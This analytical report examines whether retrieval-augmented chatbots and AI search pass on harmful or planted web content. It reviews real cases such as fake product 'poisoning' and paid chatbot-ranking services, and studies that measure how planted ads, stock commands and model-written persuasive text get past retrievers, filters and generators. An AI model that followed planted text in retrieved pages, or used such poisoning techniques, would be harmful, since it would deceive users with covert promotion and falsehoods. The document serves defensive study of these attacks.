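Two reports concern one-sided summaries of pages that were already on the web. In May 2024, Copilot described *Climate: The Movie*, a film that denies the scientific account of climate change, in terms close to the film's own. The answer accurately reflected bad sources. Tech Policy Press' *AI-Powered Web Search Gives Climate Deniers and Conspiracy Theorists Free Rein* notes that Copilot had not made anything up, since the pages it linked to supported everything in the answer.

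Researchers at Queensland University of Technology spent a week in January 2026 collecting Google results on two topics that attract conspiracy theories. One was "chemtrails", the belief that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to control the weather or climate. The other was the 15-minute city, a planning idea that puts everyday services within a short walk, which conspiracy theorists regard as a tool of surveillance. Some searches were neutral, and others used words that implied belief in the theory.

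ČT24's *Přehledy od AI v Googlu mohou podporovat šíření konspirací, popsala studie* reports that Google's AI overviews on chemtrails and 15-minute cities differed markedly when the search wording implied belief, especially for the less familiar theory. Some overviews on 15-minute cities included claims about surveillance and control. Those on chemtrails generally rejected the theory, though often just by labelling it disinformation. In an article for the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, the researchers add that one overview cited a source that linked to a conspiracy theorist's book on Amazon. They also found that ordinary search results led to videos and posts promoting the theories.

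Google replied that most AI Overviews are accurate and that they work much like traditional search, trying to match web content to the words in the query. This matching explains the problem quite well. A retriever that matches a suspicious question to pages that share the suspicion is working as designed, and the slant comes from the user and the web together, without an attacker.

### Cases with no confirmed harm from a source

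Some reports of harmful answers don't establish that the harmful text came from a retrieved page. In August 2026, for example, Tangermann and Christian followed up a Reddit user's complaint by searching Google for phrases such as "I'm alone with an African" (*Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, 2026). The AI Overview advised them to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. Searches that named people from India and several other countries gave similar results.

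The advice is insulting because of when it appears. Each sentence could have come from a sensible page on personal safety, or a model could have written it without any page, perhaps because it misinterpreted "I'm alone with" as a call for help. So removing every demeaning page from the corpus might not have prevented the answer.

Reports about Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, show that the retriever reached it but not that the answers were harmful. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* summarises tests by the Guardian in which ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on the Iranian government's links to a telecoms company and on Richard Evans, a historian who was an expert witness in a Holocaust denier's libel case. ChatGPT did not cite it when asked about media bias against Donald Trump. Many people distrust Grokipedia, but citing it counts as a harmful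 case only if the answer also repeats something false or demeaning from it.

### Planted pages

In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. The contest it described never happened. Germain told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. During the interview, Pierre-Louis found another of his invented lists, of traffic officers who were good with hula hoops, in an AI Overview.

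Because Germain made up the facts, they could only have come from him. But the test was easy because, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out, almost nobody searches for the subject, so his page had no competition. When a Business Insider reporter tried to take the title with a page of her own, the chatbot she tested still named Germain. He thought this was probably because the BBC's article and several blogs had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC had said it was untrue.

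The companies told Germain that they knew of the problem and were working on it. He also found more serious examples. In one, answers about a medical product relied on a company's fake study, and in another, financial advice was drawn from sponsored content.

In March 2026, Chinese state television ran a commercial version of the test for its annual consumer rights programme, using a nonexistent wristband called Apollo-9 that supposedly had "quantum-entanglement sensors". *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that two mainstream AI models began recommending it within hours of the release of more than a dozen promotional articles. According to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI*, the request was simply for smart health bracelet recommendations. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes a slower spread, in which one chatbot recommended the wristband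 at first and several platforms did so three days later.

ByteDance said such techniques didn't affect its chatbot Doubao, and Alibaba said they didn't affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's reply doesn't rule out an effect on Qwen's recommendations, because a model can reason well from a false page and still recommend a product that doesn't exist. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that some users still got the recommendation a day after the broadcast, although most chatbots later said the wristband wasn't real.

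The Star also recounts a Chinese media report on a real customer, a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month package from a marketing firm. During that time, the manufacturer came first in several assistants' boiler recommendations. The marketing firm had used AI to write articles and posted them from thousands of accounts. The law professor Xie Yongjiang calls this "stealth advertising" and argues that it may break a Chinese law requiring advertisements to be identifiable.

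Listed companies appear to buy similar services. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) cites an executive in the business who says that sellers meet with companies before earnings releases to shape what chatbots will tell investors, and charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter. The sellers guarantee that 80–90% of investors who ask will get the preferred version. Because this is a seller's claim about its own product, it is better evidence that a market exists than that the method works so often. Caixin Global also reports that, as countermeasures, Tencent's Yuanbao uses several layers of filtering and Alibaba's Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature.

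Like SafeRAG's soft ads, these campaigns hide a commercial motive, but they rely on many whole articles that appear to agree with each other.

### Deep-research agents and user-written pages

The study of deep-research agents by Zhang and colleagues gives the best measurements of planted promotion in material from the live web, but they did not attack any live service. They ran the open agents STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink on their 176 questions, with real Google results and GPT-4o-mini as the generator. Their software intercepted the results and added a short recommendation for an invented product, service or business to a user-written page, so nothing false went onto the web. If the search didn't return that page, the agent never saw the recommendation.

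| Agent | Runs in which the search returned the altered page | Reports naming the invented entity, among those runs | Reports naming it, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

*Results reported by Zhang and colleagues for one altered page per topic, when the agents read only the short excerpts shown in search results.*

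The figures in the third column, 38–51%, are the share of reports that name the invented entity when the search has returned the altered page, although the abstract describes them as the share that cite the planted text. Over all runs, 22–37% of reports name the entity, which is a better guide to what a user would face after such an edit. No report named the entity unless the search had returned the altered page, so the planted text caused the mentions.

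When the agents read whole Reddit threads, with three pages altered per topic, the planted text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved. They still named the entity in 30–53% of the runs that returned an altered page. The rate varied by subject. When STORM retrieved an altered page, it always recommended an invented roadside assistance service but never an invented cryptocurrency, though each result rests on only a handful of runs.

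After a draft became public, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements said people were already trying to plant text in their community. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions about supplements, most of which the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved. The search returned the planted text for 99 questions, and 46 of the 460 resulting reports (10%) recommended a compound that does not exist.

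A filter that removed clumsy text would have kept the advertisement and deleted genuine comments, because the planted text was more fluent than what people write on forums. Blocking eight platforms with user-written content stopped the attack. Zhang and colleagues say this degrades the reports, but measured quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They reasonably respond that their measure mostly reflects how well the model writes and may miss the loss of first-hand experience.

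The evidence on the commercial agents is limited to citation counts. User-written pages made up three of the 748 citations from OpenAI's agent (0.4%), compared with 12.1% for Gemini. OpenAI's agent may be much harder to influence through such pages, but a system can read pages it doesn't cite. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model, and a stronger generator might treat an unknown supplement with more caution.

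### Sorting the cases

| Case | Harm | Wording | Origin of the text | Evidence for the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's surname, 2025 | Nazi reference | Explicit | Already present | xAI's statement |
| Grok's replies on X, 2025 | Antisemitism | Explicit | Users' posts, some perhaps meant to provoke | xAI's statement, which also blames its instructions |
| National IQ figures, 2024 | Demeaning | Implicit | Already present | Hermansson and Wired traced the figures to Lynn |
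| Copilot on a climate film, 2024 | One-sided and misleading | Implicit | Already present | Links in the answer |
| 15-minute cities, 2026 | One-sided and misleading | Implicit | Already present | Comparison of summaries, links and search results |
| Hot dog ranking, 2026 | Trivial falsehood | Not toxic | Planted | Germain invented the facts |
| Apollo-9 wristband, 2026 | Deceptive promotion | Implicit | Planted | The product didn't exist |
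| Boiler brand, 2026 | Covert promotion | Implicit | Planted | Chinese media report |

Nobody in these cases planted politely worded demeaning text and got it into an answer. The confirmed planted texts were jokes or promotion, and the demeaning text was already on the web or in the thread. One possible reason is money, since a boiler maker gains from a recommendation and few people would pay to spread a veiled insult. Another is that a successful attack of this kind would be hard to notice. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

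Explicit cases are probably overrepresented in this list compared with implicit ones because they are easier to notice and share. A screenshot is enough to show that Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but it usually can't show that a summary left out half of a debate.

### How often it happens

A case report shows that a failure can happen but gives almost no information about how often it does. If Google wrote summaries for 13.7% of a billion searches, and only one summary in a million passed on something demeaning, there would still be 137 new cases to report.

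Estimating a failure rate requires a sample chosen before anyone knows the answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (July 2026) came closer to this. With NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, NPR took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The first page of ordinary search results left the stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did.

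The AI summaries in search engines did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary results, though overall they still debunked the stories more often than not. Google's usually did, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. The first objection is fair if the result is read as a failure rate for ordinary users, since NPR chose only subjects on which propaganda existed. Microsoft said its answers are grounded in search results, and the failed queries NPR had shared stopped producing summaries. xAI and the developers of the Chinese chatbots also corrected the particular answers that reporters had exposed. These corrections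 help users, but they make the cases hard to reproduce and don't show that similar questions would now get better answers.

The largest sample comes from a Washington University in St. Louis audit of 55,393 Google searches on trending topics in March and April 2026 (WashU, 2026). Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of the searches. The sites cited in the overviews were on average more credible than those on the first page of results, and fewer were user-written. The cited pages did not support, or contradicted, about 11% of the 98,020 checkable claims in the overviews.

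The 11% measures how faithful the summaries are to their sources. An overview that copied Lynn's IQ figures accurately would pass this test, as would Copilot's account of the climate film. Researchers could use the same summaries and cited pages to estimate a rate for harmful content by also having people judge whether each page was demeaning, promotional or one-sided, and whether the summary kept that quality.

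## Whether the whole argument holds

The claim by Liang and colleagues holds only if five things are true of the same passage in the same system: the retriever returns it, the filter leaves the harmful part in, the generator repeats that part, nobody notices the harm, and the harm would not have occurred without the passage. Nobody seems to have tested all five together for politely worded demeaning text. In most experiments, researchers test one or two and assume the rest.

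### Reaching the top results

Experiments often make retrieval too easy for the attacker. SafeRAG's advertisements competed with two other sentences for two places, and Dong and colleagues put their bad page directly among the search results. In practice, an attacker doesn't know how the operator will split documents or how users will word their questions. *Confundo* reports that earlier poisoning attacks became much weaker once the system split long documents into chunks, since a boundary could fall in the middle of the planted text. They also lost up to half their effect when users rephrased the question.

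This objection is serious for attacks aimed at one exact question, but a determined attacker can partly overcome it. Planted text from a model trained to write text that survives chunking and rephrasing held up well, and its success rate fell by only 7% on rephrased questions. A demeaning aside of a dozen words will also rarely be split between two chunks, but it could land in a different chunk from the facts that match the question. People who ask that question would then never receive it.

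Chunk size may matter mainly when chunks are small. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 configurations of a RAG system and found hardly any difference between chunks of 512 and 768 tokens. The main *Confundo* tests used chunks of 128 tokens, and some older attacks regained effectiveness when chunks were longer. In Pereira and colleagues' tests, the number of passages retrieved mattered more. Retrieving five instead of two raised the chance of including a planted passage by about 9 percentage points.

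### Seven attacks on a complete pipeline

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of what retrieval does to planted text. It studies attacks that alter a product page so that a shopping assistant will recommend the product. The reported success rates for the strongest of these attacks were around 80%, but those earlier tests gave the altered page directly to the generator.

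Yin and colleagues built a three-stage pipeline. A retriever picks ten products from an Amazon catalogue, a reranker (here a language model) reorders them and passes the top five to the generator, and the generator recommends three. They tested two retrievers, one that matches words and one that uses embeddings, with 200 shopping queries each. In the main trials, the attacker altered the product that normally ranked tenth, which would not otherwise have reached the generator. They ran each attack twice, first with the retriever's results held fixed, then with the altered page re-indexed and retrieved like any other.

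| Attack | Recommended, retrieval held fixed | Still in the retriever's top ten | Passed to the generator | Recommended, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock command added to the page | 43.5% | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| Model-written text, review style | 55.0% | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% |
| Model-written text, reasoning style | 49.5% | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% |
| Model-written text, refined by tree search | 56.8% | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% |
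| Optimised strings of tokens (three attacks) | 1.8% | 74.9% | 3.7% | 1.3% |

*Averages over the two retrievers, calculated from the results of Yin and colleagues. The last three columns are shares of all trials in the full pipeline.*

About one altered page in five dropped out of the retriever's top ten. The stock command lost the most, because the added words made the page less similar to the shopping query. The model-written text did much better because it stayed on topic. The reasoning style even worked better in the full pipeline than with retrieval held fixed, because the retriever ranked the page higher.

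Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated the threat. Their own rates come from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which they chose partly because it is easy to attack. The rates for a stronger assistant could be quite different.

### From planted commands to polite prose

The retrieval result favours the attacker and should extend to fluent toxic prose. Adding a one-clause toxic aside to an accurate page about sleep tablets would barely change the page's vector. The nearest equivalent in the study, the model-written text, stayed in the top ten in 88–95% of trials. If the page already ranks in the top five, the attacker only has to keep it there.

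The generator result shouldn't extend to implicit toxicity. The assistant had to name three of the five products it received, so picking at random would have named the altered one 60% of the time. When the altered page reached the generator, the rates were 72% for the stock command and 76–94% for the model-written text. The user had also asked for a recommendation, whereas a demeaning aside doesn't help answer the question.

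### What a filter can learn to catch

Filters can work very well against harms that their developers expect. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned a small guard model on attacks from 104 queries. It then detected all seven attacks, with an average F1 score of 96.9 when half the documents were attacked. But when only about one document in ten was attacked, roughly 29% of its flags were false alarms. Yang and colleagues' safety-aware retriever and Wu and Saxena's bias filter also removed most of the planted text they targeted.

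All three defences depended on examples of the attack or on a good guess about its pattern. Before fine-tuning, the same guard scored 95.6 on the stock command but close to zero on the review and reasoning styles, the two most effective attacks. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a similar gap for a language model used as a detector. The model caught 95% of documents with planted commands, but only 10% of those with fluent planted statements. In the second test it also flagged 20% of the clean documents, so a flagged document was less likely to be planted than an unflagged one. A polite insinuation contains even fewer signs that such a detector could pick up.

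A filter's decision can also depend on what else the retriever returns. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) cites work by She and colleagues in which adding harmless retrieved documents changed Llama Guard's safety result in roughly 8–11% of cases. Whether the same aside passes the filter might therefore depend on the question.

Several filters in a row should catch more than one. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) proposes checks when a document enters the corpus, when the system retrieves it and when the model answers, so a planted document has to pass all three. How much this helps depends on whether the checks make the same mistakes. If each independently misses 30% of harmful passages, 2.7% will get through, but if all three miss the same 30% because those passages are politely worded, 30% will still get through.

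Some of SafeRAG's trials don't test the filter, because Liang and colleagues insert an advertisement among passages that have already been filtered. The advertisement could reach the answer in every such trial even if the filter would have removed it every time.

### Why a generator would repeat it

For demeaning asides, the claim is weakest at the generator, which can leave them out as irrelevant. Safety training can also lead many models to omit them. In the ShieldRAG tests, GPT-4o's harmful answers and refusals together stayed below 2% on both sets of hateful text.

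The objection is much weaker when the harm is part of the answer, as when a system credits a soft ad as the source of a forecast or retrieves burglary reports for a question about a town's ethnic minority.

Surrounding a planted document with clean ones helps but doesn't fully protect the system. *Architecture Matters* (2026) compares several RAG designs, including one that works through about 2,600 clean passages for each planted one, instead of the usual nine. This design was the most robust, but the attack succeeded on about a quarter of the answerable questions. All of those failures occurred when the model reasoned about the content, not at retrieval. The comparison can't show whether the design did better because it had more clean text or because it read the text differently. The attack was also designed to change the model's answer, unlike a sneer in a retrieved passage.

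### Are more capable models safer?

Liang and colleagues found that lighter models were safer than the GPT models and DeepSeek, and suggested that powerful models may be more sensitive to their attacks. Later work mostly suggests the opposite. Dong and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were generally more resistant to bad pages, and GPT-4o resisted ShieldRAG's toxic passages far better than Llama 3 8B did.

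Much of the conflict disappears when SafeRAG's attacks are considered separately. Soft ads succeeded 62% of the time on average against the four stronger models and 57% against the four lighter ones, a difference that could easily be chance. For contradictory passages, the rates were about 31% and 30%. The large gap was for planted warnings that tell the model to refuse, which succeeded 81% of the time against the stronger models and 29% against the lighter ones. This gap is weak evidence about toxicity, because the warning contains an instruction and models that follow instructions well may be more likely to obey it.

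A more capable model can still be more vulnerable when an attack relies on its capability. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes planted evidence that misleads a model only if the model connects several statements. On one set of questions, the attack succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini 2.0 Flash as against the much smaller Llama 2 7B, which often failed to connect them. A covertly slanted passage might work the same way if the reader has to put the facts together, though nobody has shown this.

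A weak model can also look safe because it uses the retrieved documents badly and so repeats little of what they contain, whether sneers or facts. In the tests by An et al., Gemma 7B gave few unsafe answers with retrieval. But on harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the documents didn't contain the answer.

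How often a model declines to answer matters separately from its size. Pereira and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with Llama 4 Scout. gpt-oss-120b was about 8 percentage points less likely to decline to answer and about 17 points more likely to give the attacker's false answer.

The choice of measure can change the ranking too. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested five models on 15 attack scenarios each. The attack succeeded in 7 scenarios against GPT-5.3, 9 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 against Llama 4. But Claude violated safety rules in only one scenario, while GPT-5.3 and two older OpenAI models each did so in at least five (33%). Claude therefore did worse than GPT-5.3 on attack success but better on safety violations. With only 15 scenarios per model, small differences mean little.

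| Work | Planted material | What counted as success | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Soft ads, contradictions, warnings to refuse | Attack keywords in the answer | Stronger ones, mainly on warnings to refuse |
| Yang and colleagues | Toxic passages | Harmful answer or refusal | Llama 3 8B, compared with GPT-4o |
| Dong and colleagues | One unreliable web page | A described bad outcome | Mostly those without reasoning |
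| *InceptionRAG* | Evidence that needs several steps of reasoning | The attacker's false answer | Larger ones |
| Pereira and colleagues | False answers | The attacker's false answer | The one that declined less often |

A more capable model is probably better both at using its sources and at judging them. Which ability matters more depends on the task. SafeRAG's set-up gave models little opportunity to judge their sources, while the search agents had other sources to compare. Greater capability probably helps with a polite sneer, because the model is more likely to recognise it, but it may not help at all with a false credit to a financial brand unless the model can look for another source.

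### Harmful and unnoticed

The claim also requires harm that nobody notices. But if an insinuation is so faint that neither a classifier nor a reader recognises it, one may reasonably doubt whether it does any harm.

But people can be influenced without noticing. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, students who unknowingly used a poisoned system ended up closer to the attacker's position than those who used an ordinary one. Users can also accept a harmful answer and discover the problem only when it is too late. Dong and colleagues describe a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT that exposed a private key. ChatGPT had taken the code, which was malicious rather than demeaning, from an unreliable page.

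A demeaning remark in a chatbot's answer often harms someone other than the person who reads it. A reader who already shares the prejudice sees nothing wrong. The women it describes might recognise it at once, but they never see it because it appeared in somebody else's private chat. Such harm can therefore go unnoticed more easily than on a public web page, where critics can find it. This is a reason to take the premise seriously, but it does not show how much harm occurs. The experiments on hateful passages recorded what models wrote and did not test whether readers came to think less of anyone.

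### What the system would have answered anyway

Suppose an answer about a town's ethnic minority dwells on crime. The cause may be a retrieved page or an association the model learned in training. To attribute the emphasis on crime to the page, a study has to show what the system would have generated without it.

An et al. show that skipping this step can be misleading. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five retrieved paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, mostly by giving many more unsafe answers. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Yet 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer to the question. Llama still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time with those sets, and these cases made up about 82% of its unsafe answers.

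In some cases, the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, it used a document about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit with GPS. In others, it added dangerous details from its own training, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. An et al. suspect that safety training mostly teaches models to refuse questions asked without documents, and may not carry over to summarising sources.

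Llama's rate was 31.5% with unsafe documents and 7.9% with safe ones, so the full 31.5% can't be attributed to the unsafe documents. Even the difference of 23.6 percentage points might not be their effect. Unsafe documents turned up mostly for questions about malware, which the model might have answered less safely whatever it retrieved.

A better comparison keeps the question the same and changes only the documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did this in RAG-Safety-Bench, giving five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents.

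| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

*Share of harmful questions answered accurately, reported by Indira Saravanan and Fraser.*

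Every model answered far more accurately when the documents contained the answer. All five models behaved most safely with random documents, partly because they answered that the information was missing. A longer prompt is therefore not enough to make a model unsafe. With documents on the same topic, Qwen's answers became clearly more harmful than without documents, which fits the finding by An et al. The harmfulness of Gemma's, Llama's and Ministral's answers returned to about its level without documents or below it.

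The size of the effect depends on which condition is the control. For Gemma, including the answer raised accuracy by 49 percentage points compared with no documents, 66 compared with documents on the same topic, and 73 compared with random documents. The same-topic comparison is closest to a poisoning attack, since a poisoned system would normally have retrieved something relevant anyway.

RAG-Safety-Bench also provides evidence on the dispute about capability. Models that answered harmless questions better tended to answer fewer harmful ones when the documents contained the answer, with a correlation of −0.70. With only five models, a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance.

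Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three safety classifiers, which often disagreed, and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two flagged it. LlamaGuard and WildGuard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.66, but each agreed only moderately with ShieldGemma, at 0.47 and 0.48. ShieldGemma flagged fewer answers about cyberattacks than LlamaGuard did (4.2% compared with 24.0%), but more about radiological weapons. The overall trends were similar whichever classifier they used, so a difference between two conditions is more trustworthy than a single rate of harm.

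The ideal control for a planted sneer would be the same page with only the sneer removed. Removing the whole page would also take away facts and let another page into the results, either of which could change the answer. A less careful control is enough for an invented brand, because the model could hardly have named it without the planted text. Tests for bias need a more careful control, since the models tested by Zhao and colleagues already favoured one side before they retrieved anything.

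### From five premises to one probability

Yin and colleagues followed the same pages through every stage, so their results can be multiplied. With the word-matching retriever, 50.5% of the pages with a stock command stayed in the top ten. Of those, 30.7% reached the generator, and of those, 77.4% led to a recommendation:

0.505 × 0.307 × 0.774 ≈ 0.12

The product of these factors necessarily matches the observed 12% success rate, because each factor is calculated only from the pages that passed the previous stage.

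Separate tests of each stage don't give these factors. Suppose one test finds that 70% of planted passages get past a retriever, another that 70% get past a filter, and a third that 70% get past a generator. Multiplying gives 34%, but this is correct only if passing one stage has no bearing on passing the next. If the same 70 passages out of 100 pass every stage, the overall rate is 70%. If each stage stops a different 30, only 10 get through. In general, for three stages with separate success rates p₁, p₂ and p₃,

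max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2) ≤ P(all three) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, p₃)

If an attack succeeds 60% of the time at each stage, the lower limit on its overall success rate is zero, because it may never pass all the stages in the same attempt. The stock command is a mild real example of this conflict between stages. Of the seven attacks, it was the best at moving a page up the reranker's list, but the words that did this also made the retriever more likely to drop the page.

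Multiplying figures from different papers is worse still, because the product does not describe any one system or passage. For example, multiplying the three figures below gives 33%. ShieldRAG's toxic text, which was written to rank well, ranked first for 95% of HotpotQA questions. The best classifier in 2023 missed 58% of toxic GPT-3.5 chatbot replies. SafeRAG's 60% average for soft ads concerns Chinese advertisements that do not demean anyone.

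Even within one system, a rate measured for one component may change when another component changes. Pereira and colleagues found that the retriever's effect on attack success depended strongly on the dataset, and that the effect of retrieving more passages depended on both the retriever and the dataset.

The product is still useful for seeing which premise matters most. The following values are illustrative guesses for two pages, one containing a demeaning aside and the other a soft ad for an invented brand.

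| Premise, given the earlier ones | Demeaning aside | Soft ad |
|---|---|---|
| The retriever returns the passage | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The filter leaves the harmful part in | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The generator repeats it | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| It does harm and nobody notices | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The passage caused it | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| **All five** | **0.024** | **0.189** |

On these figures, the aside causes unnoticed harm for about 24 questions in 1,000 and the advertisement for about 189. Most of the difference comes from the generator. If the filter missed every aside, the aside's figure would rise only to about 27 in 1,000, but if the generator repeated asides as often as advertisements, it would rise to about 146.

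At a rate of 2.4%, it is hard to say that harmful text passes "easily" on a single question, but that rate may be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which reader is affected. If 100 people asked relevant questions and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰, or about 91%. In practice the outcomes would be correlated, because a page that ranks well for one question tends to rank well for similar ones, so an attacker might reach many of the people who ask about a subject, or none.
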